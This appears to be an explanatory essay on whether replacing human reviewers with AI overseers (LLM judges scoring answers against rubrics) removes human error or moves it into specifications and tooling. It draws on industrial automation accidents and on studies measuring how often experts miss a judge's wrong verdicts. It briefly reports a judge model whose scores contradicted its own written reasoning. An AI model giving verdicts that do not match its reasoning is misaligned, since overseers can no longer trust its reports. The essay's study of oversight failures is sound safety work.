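# Does Automating Oversight Remove Human Error or Move It into Specifications and Tools?

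## Human reviewers, AI overseers and the claim that error moves

An AI overseer is an automated system that judges the outputs or actions of another AI system in place of a person. Companies that build or deploy language models need many such judgments, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe to show to a customer, and which of two drafts is better. Human reviewers, meaning people who judge individual outputs or actions, can do this well, but Dev, Sloan and colleagues note in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) that human review is expensive and hard to scale. Developers now give much of the work to language models instead.

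Besides cost, automated oversight is attractive because human reviewers get tired, skim and contradict one another. Human error can remain after they are replaced, because people still write the standard that the overseer applies, choose the model inside it and program everything around it, and they can make mistakes at all of those jobs. Long before language models, Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems in automated plants.

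The question is most pressing for scalable oversight, methods meant to keep supervision effective when people cannot easily check an AI system's work. If nobody can reread the work and tell whether the overseer judged it correctly, a mistake in setting up the overseer may go unnoticed for a long time.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" more narrowly than most people would. They reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for governance and after-the-fact work, which often means detecting and correcting failures. Under these definitions, an automated judge that blocks a bad answer before the user sees it exercises control. The term "AI overseer" covers both functions, but a mistake in a blocking filter causes harm immediately, while a mistake in a later audit leaves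 some time to find it.

### One answer, two kinds of review

Suppose a user asks a health chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on a blood thinner, and the chatbot answers that a normal dose is fine. The correct verdict is "fail", because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The drug's leaflet warns about this near the end.

Under human review, a reviewer opens the answer, checks it against the leaflet and the company's guidelines, and marks it. Other people have already made less noticeable decisions. A manager chose which answers to send for review and how many minutes to allow for each. Others wrote the guidelines, designed the screen, picked the documents that appear on it, and decided what happens to an answer marked "fail". Human review therefore has its own specification. If the overseer inherits a bad guideline that reviewers were already following, the resulting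 error should not be counted as one that automation created.

To score the same answer, an AI overseer needs a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts a separate rubric for each question, working from a reference answer, and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then gave each label a numerical weight by hand. No person wrote the individual criteria, but people chose the reference answers, the drafting instructions, the labels and the weights. They also chose to phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting the criterion raises the score. If another team used the scheme but by mistake wrote "contains misinformation", it would reward misinformation.

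Someone has to choose the judge model, the language model inside the overseer that receives the rubric and gives the verdicts. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, recommends a judge that is at least as capable as the model under review and comes from a different model family, because models tend to favor outputs from their own family. It concedes that neither condition is enforceable and that a team may have good reason to break either, usually cost or availability.

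The judge model receives the answer along with a judge prompt, which contains the instructions and context for its task. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the prompt includes the user's original request, reference material and an instruction to evaluate strictly. The code cuts the reference material to fit the model's input limit. In the ibuprofen case, the reference material is the leaflet, so whoever sets the cutoff decides, probably without thinking about it, whether the judge model receives the warning at the end.

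More code extracts the scores from the judge model's reply. In *Rubric-Grounded RL*, it also forces any score outside the permitted range back inside it, to cope with malformed replies. This is sensible, but a corrected score looks like any other unless somebody has also arranged to log the correction. The scores then have to become one number, and Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of producing it. In one, the judge model checks each criterion separately, and a formula adds the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight. In the other, the judge model receives the whole rubric and returns a single overall score, so people don't have to tune weights, but the trade-offs are left to the model.

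Finally, somebody decides how to use the overseer's score. A company may withhold answers that score below a threshold. Or it may use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Before the overseer is put to use, somebody also has to decide, based on some test, that it is good enough. Dev and colleagues treat the judge model, rubric and prompt template as one configuration, and report that developers rarely test such configurations systematically.

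### Slips, mistakes and latent errors

Medicine and industrial safety already have terms for the errors that can occur at these points. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report on patient safety, defines an error as the failure of a planned action to go as intended or the use of a wrong plan to achieve an aim. It calls failures of execution "slips", such as writing the wrong dose of the right drug, and failures of planning "mistakes", such as choosing the wrong drug after a wrong diagnosis. A rubric author can make a slip by typing the wrong weight, or a mistake by acting on a false belief about what a good answer contains.

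Sorting human errors by job also helps with AI overseers. A specification error is a human mistake in stating what the overseer should reward, penalize or look at, such as the word "contains" in the pitfall criterion. A tooling error is a human mistake in the code, data handling or settings that carry out the specification, such as a careless cut to the leaflet.

Errors also differ in how soon their effects appear. The Institute of Medicine calls an error active when a frontline operator makes it and its effects follow almost immediately. A latent error is further removed from the operator, in poor design, faulty maintenance or bad management decisions, and stays hidden until conditions expose it. A reviewer who misses the warning commits an active error. Nearly everything that can go wrong in setting up an overseer is latent, and the Institute lists the routine processes of computer programs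 among the places where latent errors can be hidden.

The distinction comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) traces latent conditions to designers, builders, procedure writers and top management, but adds that their decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be". For example, a team might reasonably cut long leaflets because nearly all of them put the important warnings first. The ibuprofen leaflet then exposes a weakness in that decision, though the team was not wrong to accept it.

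### Why a wrong line reaches further than a slip

A tired reviewer who passes the ibuprofen answer lets one bad answer through. The next answer gets a fresh judgment, perhaps from somebody else. If two people read the same answer, one may catch what the other missed. *MERCI Cards* suggests that a team may also treat low agreement among reviewers as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous, and revise it.

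A mistake in a rubric line carries over from one judgment to the next. Suppose the author includes the criterion "advises the user to ask a doctor before doing anything". This is sound for the ibuprofen question. But a user with crushing chest pain should be told to call an ambulance, and the overseer will mark down every answer that says so for as long as the line stays in the rubric. Running the judge model again will not help, because it uses the same line, and neither will averaging over many answers, because the errors do not cancel. Safety engineers call this a common-cause error, meaning one mistake that makes many judgments wrong in the same way. If the verdicts are used as rewards, the trained model will also learn to give the worse advice.

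*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same pattern in research that uses one model to explain the inner workings of another. Human investigators are somewhat independent of each other, whereas a single explaining model can carry its systematic errors into everything it analyzes. Adding different judge models does not reliably fix this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated the confident errors of another kind of automated judge far more often than expected. One possible explanation in the paper is that the criterion text points clearly to one answer, so every judge that works from the text gives that answer, even when the human label differs.

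A wrong line, however, affects only the cases it applies to, which may be few, and it changes a verdict only where it has enough weight to tip the result. Human errors are also not fully independent of one another. Reason stresses that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. A team of reviewers trained on the same bad guideline will repeat the same bad judgment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls the assumption that a human is naturally independent of the machine the weakest part of the usual case for oversight. People who work with an AI assistant read its output and adopt its assumptions.

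Automation also makes some errors easier to correct, which critics tend to overlook. An organization that finds a bad line in a rubric can correct it once and rerun every stored case, but it can't do the same for a year of scattered mistakes by human reviewers.

### Removed, moved or new

Replacing human reviewers with an AI overseer can affect error in three ways, and people who argue about whether error moves often don't distinguish them. The ibuprofen answer can illustrate all three.

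Automation removes human error when code passes the judge model the whole leaflet, which a tired reviewer used to skim, and the model correctly fails the answer. No person has taken over the task in which the reviewer made mistakes.

Human error moves when an engineer carelessly sets the cut too short. The warning goes unread, as it did with the tired reviewer, but now because of a setting. This is error displacement, in which a change removes human error from one task but creates another task where human error occurs.

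In a case of new machine error, the judge model receives the full leaflet and a sound rubric but still passes the faulty answer, even though no person made a mistake. Dev and colleagues encountered something similar when one of their judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, frequently gave scores that did not match its written reasoning. They replaced it with another model for that test.

A bad answer that slips through looks the same whether an engineer or the judge model is at fault, so counting wrong verdicts cannot separate displaced human error from machine error. A reviewer can test for the difference by giving a careful person exactly what the judge model received, cuts included, and asking them to apply the rubric literally. If the person also passes the answer, the fault probably lies in the specification or the tooling; if the person fails it, the judge model is more likely at fault. The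 check is imperfect because people tend to repair bad instructions with common sense without noticing.

It is fairer to count a judge model's error as human error only when a person failed at a task that the available information allowed them to do properly. For example, a team that saw scores contradicting the reasoning and kept the model anyway would have made a human mistake. If every failure of the model counted as human error because someone chose the model, error could never be removed, and the displacement claim would be true whatever happened.

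### Weak, middle and strong forms of the claim

In its weak form, the displacement claim is that some human error moves. USENIX's *ACME*, a brief outline from an association of computer-systems specialists, makes nearly the same claim, that automation shifts some errors from operators to design. An investigator can support the weak form by tracing one wrong verdict to a human mistake in a rubric, prompt or program, made in a task that did not exist before oversight was automated. Refuting it would require showing that a whole overseer contains no such mistake, which is hardly possible. The weak form is therefore safe to believe, but it gives a manager little help in deciding whether to automate.

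The middle form of the claim adds that the moved errors are harder to see and affect more cases. USENIX calls design errors harder to detect, tolerate and fix, and *Reflections on Human Error* expects automation in cockpits and elsewhere to bring "fewer, but more critical errors". Specification and tooling errors would support the middle form if they went undetected longer than reviewers' errors did and each changed more verdicts. They would count against it if teams caught them early, before they affected many cases.

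The case for reach is stronger than the case for visibility, for the reasons already given. Visibility can be argued either way. Anyone can read and criticize a rubric, whereas a reviewer's reasons for a verdict often go unrecorded. Reason also holds that people can find and remedy latent conditions before an accident, while the specific forms of active failures are hard to foresee. But a rubric's openness helps only if someone reads it, and the Institute of Medicine observes that technology can let fewer people do a job that several used to share, which may weaken the group's ability to discover errors and recover from them.

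The strong form of the claim that error moves is that automation does not reduce total error. Dawes (2012) comes close to this in *Flight Software Effects on the Ground*, crediting Reason's earlier book with the view that automation only relocates human error, so that designers, maintenance staff and supervisors make the mistakes that operators used to make. But Dawes also grants in the same presentation that automation has eliminated some sources of error while introducing new ones. The strong form does not follow from the middle form, because a few far-reaching errors can do more or less total harm than many small ones.

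Testing the strong form means having human reviewers and the AI overseer judge the same answers, comparing their verdicts with a standard that neither produced, and adding up each side's wrong verdicts, weighted by the harm they do. If the overseer's total is clearly lower, the strong form is false for that job. If it is not lower, the strong form holds where specification and tooling errors make up the difference. Where the judge model is poor at the task, the replacement has failed for another reason, and rewriting the rubric will not fix it.

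The figure developers most often offer is the overseer's agreement with the previous human reviewers, which shows much less than it appears to. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that high agreement does not establish that the two are rating the same thing. They may also agree because both follow the same bad guideline, and where they disagree, the overseer may be right.

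A direct comparison is not always possible, particularly before the overseer exists. Safety engineers with the same problem use human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for identifying the human errors possible in a system and estimating their likelihood. *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the aim as assessing "the human contribution to risk". According to the Energy Institute's *Human reliability analysis* (2011), some of the techniques produce a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion. For an overseer, an analyst would need that probability for each job in the set-up, and an estimate of how many verdicts a failure there would spoil.

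The analyst would also need to estimate dependence, which is how much one failure raises the chance of another. A colleague who hears the author explain the chest-pain criterion before checking it may accept the author's assumption too, and would then catch far fewer errors than an independent reviewer.

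## Where errors arose in automated industrial plants

Chemical plants, power stations and airlines automated the work of human operators decades before anyone built an AI overseer, and investigators have documented many of the failures that followed. Their reports are good evidence of where human error occurred after automation, but much weaker evidence of whether it became less common.

### The designer's errors and the operator's leftovers

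Bainbridge wrote about designers who consider the operator unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate the operator from the plant. She saw two ironies in this attitude, meaning outcomes directly opposite to what people might expect. First, the designers' own errors cause trouble. Second, designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the rest. These may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought much about supporting.

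In the plants Bainbridge had in mind, the operator mostly had to monitor the automatic equipment and take over when it failed. A designer's error therefore tends to reach the operator when the process is already behaving strangely. Monitoring also does little to catch errors in the rules. A computer that applies fully specified rules may work faster and weigh more variables than a person can follow. The operator then cannot check in real time that it is applying the rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, so the operator will miss a wrong rule whose results look acceptable.

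Bainbridge gave no figures for designers' errors. She reported that people had collected some but were reluctant to publish them because the numbers were hard to interpret. Plants may report some types of error more readily than others, and people may disagree about where an error originated. Both difficulties also affect later incident studies.

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared Bainbridge's paper with later accidents. One began when the captain and staff captain of a cruise ship switched on a navigation system and entered the wrong sea state, one of the settings it uses to steer. The ship began to wander. When alarms warned that it had reached its turn limit, the officers silenced them by raising the limit, which also let the rudder move further. They then handed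 over to the second mate, who did not know about the settings. As the turns grew, the mate took manual control and made them worse. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

Until the mate took over, the navigation system had steered as its logic and settings required. A person steering by hand doesn't have to enter a sea state, so automation had displaced the error into the settings. An engineer who loosens an AI overseer's threshold because the overseer flags too many answers takes a similar risk. But the accident also involved an active error at the controls, and investigators cited inadequate training on the system.

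Strauch chose accidents that illustrate Bainbridge's ironies. They are good evidence that the same problems recurred for more than thirty years, but they do not show how common the problems were, because the review does not count the voyages and flights on which the automation worked.

### An alarm that measured the wrong thing

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz gives a smaller and clearer example in *Control*, a chapter of *What Went Wrong?*. A water supply normally had enough pressure for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff could switch to another supply. When somebody shut off the supply by mistake, the water trapped in the line stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The designers had asked for an alarm that detected low pressure, but they wanted to know whether water was available.

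This is a simple specification error, but testing the alarm against its specification would not have found it. A technician who let the pressure drop would have heard the alarm and approved it. To find the error, someone had to ask when a line can hold pressure but deliver no water. The same kind of question arises whenever an AI overseer uses a criterion in place of something harder to observe.

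However, whoever shut off the supply made an active error, and the designers had made a latent one. An investigator who has to record a single primary cause must choose between them, and that choice determines whether the incident looks like ordinary operator error or evidence that error moves from operators to designers.

The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island involved a very similar design fault. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a relief valve that stuck open and an indicator light that showed only that the valve had received a command to shut. Nothing displayed its actual position. The crew did not realize that water was escaping and cut back the emergency supply. According to Strauch, managers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems after the accident. Counting it only as operator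 error would overlook the person who decided what the light should indicate.

Sheridan and Nadler also retell a case from a British chemical plant in which every component worked. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into its condenser. Its programmers had instructions to make it leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil when catalyst had already gone into the reactor but the cooling water had only just begun to increase. It sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate, as specified. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. The rule was wrong for that stage of the process, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

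A human operator given the same instruction might have turned up the cooling water anyway. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that designed systems mostly function because people adapt in this way, since the designers' idea of the job never quite matches the job itself. In one of their examples, anesthesia teams had to go through an elaborate set-up before each operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure on a new monitoring system.

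If Hollnagel and Dekker are right, some of the specification errors that appear after automation existed before it, but they did no harm until the people working around them were removed. An organization about to replace its reviewers with an AI overseer would benefit from finding out which of its guidelines those reviewers routinely ignore.

### Three collections of incidents

Single cases can show that such errors happen. Three larger collections of cases allow some comparison with other causes, though how their compilers chose the cases affects what the figures mean.

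HSE, the British safety regulator, published *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on why industrial control systems fail. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a notice for facilities managers, gives the booklet's breakdown of 34 incidents by primary cause. Inadequate specification accounted for 44% (15 incidents), changes after commissioning for 20% (7), design and implementation for 15% (5), operation and maintenance for 15% (5), and installation and commissioning for 6% (2). FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of control-system failures are built in before operation begins.

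These figures support the displacement claim less strongly than they appear to. Faulty specifications caused three times as many incidents as operation and maintenance together, but HSE assembled the booklet to raise awareness, using case studies in which people could have prevented obvious defects. The cases are therefore not a random sample and may well include more preventable design faults than would be likely elsewhere. Even with a random sample of 34, the usual 95% confidence interval around the 44% would run from about 29% to 61%. The analysis is also old, carried over unchanged from the 1995 edition, though HSE considered the lessons still valid.

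A less obvious problem is that the set contains only control-system failures. It would exclude an accident caused by an operator misreading a gauge while the control system worked properly. The percentages describe how control systems fail, but they leave out most of the errors operators made before control systems took over their work. They therefore cannot establish that error moved from operators to control systems.

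A fifth of the incidents came from changes made after commissioning, when the systems were already running. Rubrics and prompts are far easier to change than a plant's wiring, so organizations that use them have more chances to make this kind of mistake, and the remedies should include change control.

*Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (Gertman, Hallbert and colleagues, 2002) provides a larger count of errors, from commercial nuclear plants. The study, done for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), started with events from 1992 to 1997 in which the calculated chance of reactor core damage, given what had failed, was at least about 1 in 100,000. The researchers added two later events that they thought pertinent. Of the 48 events they reviewed, they excluded 11 in which human performance had played no part.

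In the remaining 37, the team identified 270 human errors, of which 220 were latent and 50 active. It counted an error as latent if somebody made it before the event began, and as active if it set off the event or occurred during the response. Adding up the subcategories in the NRC report gives this breakdown:

| Area of work | Latent errors | Active errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operations | 31 | 41 |
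| Design and design changes | 67 | 3 |
| Maintenance | 54 | 4 |
| Procedures | 25 | 1 |
| Correcting known or reported problems | 33 | 0 |
| Management and supervision | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 220 | 50 |

Fewer than a third of the latent errors in the table concerned design, so the ratio of more than four to one does not mean that designers made four errors for every operator's error. Maintenance accounted for 54 of the latent errors and operations staff for 31. Overall, operations had slightly more errors than design, 72 against 70, but design errors appeared in 81% of the events, compared with 54% for operations.

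The ratio also depends on how long people had to make each kind of error. Latent errors can accumulate over years of design and maintenance, whereas active errors have to occur in the short period around an event, so there would probably be more latent errors even if people were equally careful at both times. The team also excluded events without a human contribution, so it was bound to find human error in every event it analyzed.

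The NRC report also counts only the operators' contribution to the risk, although it acknowledges that operating crews successfully ended every event. Someone using the report to decide whether to remove the crew would see their 41 active errors but no count of the actions they took to end the events.

Sheridan and Nadler's review, written at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, is the broadest of the three collections and the least suited to counting. The abstract gives 37 accidents, but the table in the report lists 38. The cases come from published accounts, many of them in books about design failures, and include Bhopal, the confusing "butterfly ballot" in Florida's 2000 election, and video recorder remote controls. The review also covers several accidents unrelated to automation, to show that simple misjudgments can have serious consequences.

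For each case, the review marks whether design, procedure, management or training was relevant, in the author's judgment. Most cases have more than one mark, and all four factors are marked often. Sheridan and Nadler conclude that nearly every failure came from poor design of the combined human-machine system rather than random failure of the human or the machine. The review is a good list of things to look for, but they were collecting lessons for a new air traffic system and had no reason to pick cases in typical proportions, so the number of marks for each factor is weak evidence of how often it causes failures.

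### Why a large share may mean that nothing has moved

All three collections include only failures, so they can show what share of failures had a certain cause but not how often those failures occurred. The strong form of the displacement claim is about rates, such as failures per hour of operation, per flight or, for an AI overseer, per verdict. If other failures become rarer, the share due to specifications can rise a great deal while the rate of specification failures stays the same.

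Suppose a group of plants has 100 incidents a year, 20 of them due to bad specifications and 80 to everything else, mostly slips by operators. The plants then automate. A year later, an investigator finds that specifications caused 44% of incidents, as in the HSE figures. Very different histories could have produced that result, even if the plants ran for the same number of hours in both years:

| What happened | Specification incidents | Other incidents | Total | Specification share |
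|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before automation | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Other incidents fell and nothing moved | 20 | 25 | 45 | 44% |
| Specifications improved as well | 11 | 14 | 25 | 44% |
| Some error moved, but the total fell | 31 | 39 | 70 | 44% |
| The total stayed the same | 44 | 56 | 100 | 44% |

If only the other incidents fell, automation prevented 55 incidents and added none, yet specifications went from a minor cause to the leading one. Specifications may even have improved, as long as everything else improved faster. Only the last row matches the strong form's prediction, with 24 more specification incidents offsetting 24 fewer of the other kinds. An investigator who has only the 44% figure cannot tell which row is true.

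The number of incidents also depends on the plants' total operating hours. If the number of plants had tripled while specification incidents rose from 20 to 40, the number of incidents per plant would have fallen by a third.

A medical case in Sheridan and Nadler's review shows why these numbers are needed. Patient-controlled pumps deliver painkillers within limits that a nurse programs. In 2000 a healthy woman who had just given birth died after a pump gave her four times the lethal dose of morphine. Later investigations estimated that programming errors with such pumps had caused between 65 and 650 deaths. The pumps created the task of programming, so these deaths are good evidence for the weak form of the claim. But even with an exact number of deaths, we would need to know how many patients used the pumps, and how often nurses gave fatal doses to similar patients by hand, to tell whether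 the pumps made pain relief more dangerous.

Teams that run AI overseers can make the same mistake with their own error logs. A team that traces most of the overseer's wrong verdicts to the rubric knows what to fix first, but not whether the rubric causes more wrong verdicts than the reviewers' old guidelines did. The rubric's share of the errors will tend to grow as the judge model gets better at everything else, even if the rubric causes no more errors than before.

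### Plants before and after automation

A fair test compares the same job before and after automation, counting the failures and the amount of work in each period. One suitable job is regulating the water supplied to a nuclear plant's steam generators during reactor startup, which can be done manually or automatically. Mistakes can trip the reactor, or shut it down abruptly.

According to *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, from the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, operators used to control the water level at low power through "tricky manual manipulations" that sometimes ended in a trip. Duke Energy's upgrades at its McGuire and Catawba stations, a four-year project begun in 2006, made automatic control possible at those power levels, which NEI counts among the main benefits. Automation plausibly removed a source of human error here, but NEI doesn't say how often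 the trips happened, and it has a reason to pick successes because it wants regulators to approve more upgrades.

*Design and operation of a digital low-power feedwater control system for PWRs* describes a similar change at St. Lucie, a Florida plant, where a digital controller replaced a manual start-up procedure between 2% and 15% of full power. The report describes the controller as reliable and says it helped avoid four potential trips. That count depends on someone's judgment that the trips would otherwise have happened. To estimate how much the controller reduced error, an analyst would also need the number of start-ups, the number of trips under manual control, and the number of trips the controller itself caused.

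The clearest before-and-after numbers come from the Oconee nuclear station in South Carolina, but they cover equipment failures. Power Magazine reports that component failures in the old control system commonly caused two reactor trips a year. Duke Energy finished installing a digital replacement in late 1998, and equipment failures in the new system had caused no trips by the time of the article. The old system was already automatic, so its trips were not operators' errors.

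The measure also covers only trips from equipment failure. If an engineer had programmed a bad control rule and sound equipment had carried it out, the resulting trip would not have counted, so the record could have stayed perfect while specification errors increased. Duke reduced the risk of such errors by converting the control algorithms the plant already used before adding improvements based on experience. The new system thus began with a specification that years of operation had tested. A company could similarly start its AI overseer on the guidelines its reviewers actually follow, though the overseer would inherit any mistakes in them.

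In *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, Feary and Roth (2014) hold that automation has increased reliability and improved safety overall in safety-critical fields, while also introducing new ways to fail. They say rare events with several interacting causes are particularly hard to assess. Their view contradicts the strong claim that automation only moves error, but it is a summary by specialists rather than a measurement.

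Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, is closer to the strong form, stating that major accidents in the process industries have not decreased despite continuing automation. But if production grew while the number of accidents stayed level, the industries became safer per unit of output, so the question remains open without production figures. Wen concludes more modestly that better automation does not seem able to eliminate the risk, which hardly anyone would dispute.

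Wen also lists typical failure probabilities that safety analysts use in planning. An automatic control loop fails about once in 100 demands, as does a trained person who is not under stress. An operator responding to an alarm fails about once in 10. If these figures are right, automating a familiar, low-stress task gains little, while automating the response to an alarm could reduce failures tenfold. But the figures are planning assumptions, and the one for control loops may be too low. Wen complains that research on automatic systems concentrates on mechanical and common-cause failures and neglects failures of integration and uncertainty in the underlying models. The figure could therefore easily omit failures in which a control loop correctly carries out a bad rule.

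Aviation and computerized prescribing are good places to look for better tests, because airlines count their flights and hospitals can count prescriptions. In any field, a before-and-after comparison is convincing only if it includes failures from every cause, including errors by the people who designed the new system. It also needs a long enough baseline, because managers are more likely to automate after a bad year, and the following year would probably have been better anyway. If the plant retrained its staff or replaced its pumps at the same time, those changes account for some of the improvement, and a similar plant that did not automate would make a useful comparison.

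### How much of the claim the record supports

The weak form of the displacement claim, that some human error moves, is well supported. The cruise ship's officers and the nurses who programmed pumps made errors in tasks that automation had created, and the chemical plant's computer carried out a faulty instruction that people had written.

The industrial record supports only part of the middle form, which adds that the moved errors are harder to see and affect more cases. Kletz's alarm gave no sign of trouble until somebody shut off the water. Bainbridge adds that automatic control can "camouflage" a growing failure by correcting for it until it no longer can. Sheridan and Nadler describe this happening on a commuter flight near Chicago in 1994. Ice was pulling the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot countered the pull without the crew's knowledge until it reached its limit and disengaged.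 The aircraft then rolled sharply, and the surprised crew could not regain control.

People sometimes knew about latent problems and left them alone. Gertman and colleagues found that in 41% of the nuclear events, staff had failed to notice or respond to negative trends, industry notices or design problems. Twelve of the 270 errors were failures to correct deficiencies that staff already knew about. Making these deficiencies easier to see would not have been enough to get them corrected.

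There is less evidence on how many cases each error affects. None of the breakdowns by cause measures how many times a bad specification led to a failure, and some of the worst specifications did harm only in an unusual combination of circumstances. The industrial studies therefore give little support to the argument that an overseer's errors affect more cases, and that argument has to rest on how overseers work.

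These records provide no good support for the strong form of the claim, that automation does not reduce total error. The incident collections cannot test it. The reactor start-up cases suggest that automation did reduce total error in that one job, but they lack the error rates needed to confirm this. Those rates would have been easiest to collect while operators still controlled the water by hand. An organization that plans to replace its human reviewers can still measure how many errors they make per thousand answers before it replaces them.

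## What human reviewers miss and what people must still do after they are replaced

An organization can measure its reviewers' errors only on answers whose correct verdict it already knows. It can't get those verdicts from the reviewers' own records, because they contain the mistakes it wants to count. One solution is to take sound answers, add a known fault to each, and slip them into the reviewers' normal queue. Experts with plenty of time can confirm which of the other answers are good.

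### Misses, false alarms and disagreement

The miss rate, m, is the share of bad answers that reviewers pass, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good answers that they fail. An organization needs to measure both, since a reviewer can get a miss rate of zero by failing every answer. If a fraction p of answers are bad, reviewers give the wrong verdict on a fraction pm + (1 − p)f of all answers.

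Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 answers from the health chatbot are bad, and that human reviewers pass 20% of the bad answers and fail 4% of the good ones. They make 48 wrong verdicts, of which 10 are misses and 38 are false alarms. An AI overseer that makes 5 misses and 76 false alarms gives 81 wrong verdicts. The company might still prefer the AI, because missing a bleeding risk can do far more harm than a needless second look.

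A test of reviewers needs many planted errors. If reviewers miss 20 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their true miss rate runs from about 13% to 29%, so the test could not show that an overseer with a 15% miss rate was any better. Planted errors should be about as subtle and as rare as real ones, because people who keep finding faults probably read more carefully than people who find one a week. But at one planted error per hundred answers, a team has to review 10,000 answers to get a hundred results. Testers are therefore tempted to plant errors more often, which may make the reviewers' miss rate look lower than it is in their normal work.

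A team can measure a reviewer's consistency by showing them the same answer twice. If the reviewer changes the verdict a month later, one of the two verdicts was wrong, even if the team can't tell which. Giving one answer to several reviewers shows how much they differ from each other. Neither method reveals an error that every reviewer makes every time.

Reviewers' errors can include random scatter, which varies from one reading or reviewer to the next, and a shared bias, which pushes all the reviewers in the same direction. Suppose reviewers' scores have a shared bias of b points and independent scatter with a standard deviation of σ points. The average of n reviewers' scores then has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. With a bias of half a point and scatter of one point, this is 1.25 for one reviewer and 0.33 for twelve. The bias accounts for 0.25 of that 0.33, and adding more reviewers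 won't reduce it.

The same reasoning applies to pass-or-fail verdicts. If two reviewers each miss 20% of planted errors and their misses are independent, only 4% of the errors should get past both. If 15% get past both, the reviewers are mostly missing the same errors.

An AI overseer can remove much of the scatter in human reviewers' judgments but may keep the bias in their guidelines, so a baseline that records only how often reviewers disagree could make the AI look better than it is.

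### Experts reviewing AI answers

An expert can overlook most of the flaws in difficult AI answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with a single clinician on 222 model-written answers to medical exam questions. The researchers had picked questions likely to provoke mistakes, and 160 of the answers were flawed. The clinician correctly identified the flaw in 34% of those (95% confidence interval 26% to 43%), while the best model tested, from 2025, identified it in 80%.

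The 34% is the share of flawed answers for which a language model judged that the clinician's description of the flaw matched one written by another expert, so a clinician who rejected a bad answer for a different but valid reason got no credit. Recchia and colleagues also report how well the clinician sorted good answers from bad, but only as an F1 score of 0.55, which combines the share of good answers that the clinician accepted with the share of accepted answers that were good. A clinician who accepted all 62 good answers and 102 of the flawed ones would score about 0.55, and so would one who accepted 40 good answers and 44 flawed ones. The first would miss 64% of the flawed answers and the second 28%, so an organization measuring its own reviewers should count the good and flawed answers they accept separately.

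Results on other material varied widely. Three clinicians deciding by majority vote identified the error in 85% of flawed sentences about surgery, although there were only 39 such sentences. Experts found the fault in 60% of flawed arguments about whether a computer program worked, but in only 26% of those that reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Recchia and colleagues caution that experts did not always agree on what the fault was, so some of these failures may be differences of opinion. Even so, the rates range so widely that a company cannot use a figure from another field as its human baseline.

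### Experts checking an AI judge

After a company replaces its reviewers, somebody still has to check the overseer's verdicts. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well people do this. Its overseer scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and whether the pace suits the intended learner. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the overseer's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale, and could revise their own scores.

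To plant errors, the researchers had replaced some of the overseer's scores with scores at least two points away. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but did not tell them about the planted errors. Afterwards they discarded planted scores that were not clearly wrong or that an expert could not check from the video alone. This left 26 planted errors, each seen by all 12 experts.

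The experts caught 44% of the planted wrong scores, meaning that they rated their agreement with the score as 1 or 2. By the same measure, they wrongly flagged 10% of the overseer's correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Even when the planted score was four points off, at the opposite end of the scale, they caught only 55%.

Dong and colleagues emphasize a more flattering result, that experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct score 77% of the time. This shows that the experts weren't accepting everything blindly. But people checking an overseer see one verdict at a time, not a good one and a bad one side by side, so the 44% is a better indication of how many bad verdicts would get through.

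In practice the catch rate could well be lower. The researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores, which would be a very high error rate for a working overseer, and they excluded errors that required outside knowledge. But an expert who had doubts and marked a 3 counts as having missed the error.

Experts often objected to the overseer's score without changing their own. They revised their ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of those where the overseer was correct. Keeping a rating can be the right response, because a person who scored the video correctly the first time should not change that score when the overseer gets it wrong. But an organization that acts only on changed ratings will miss these objections. A team that uses people to check an overseer should treat the disagreement itself as a reason to review the case.

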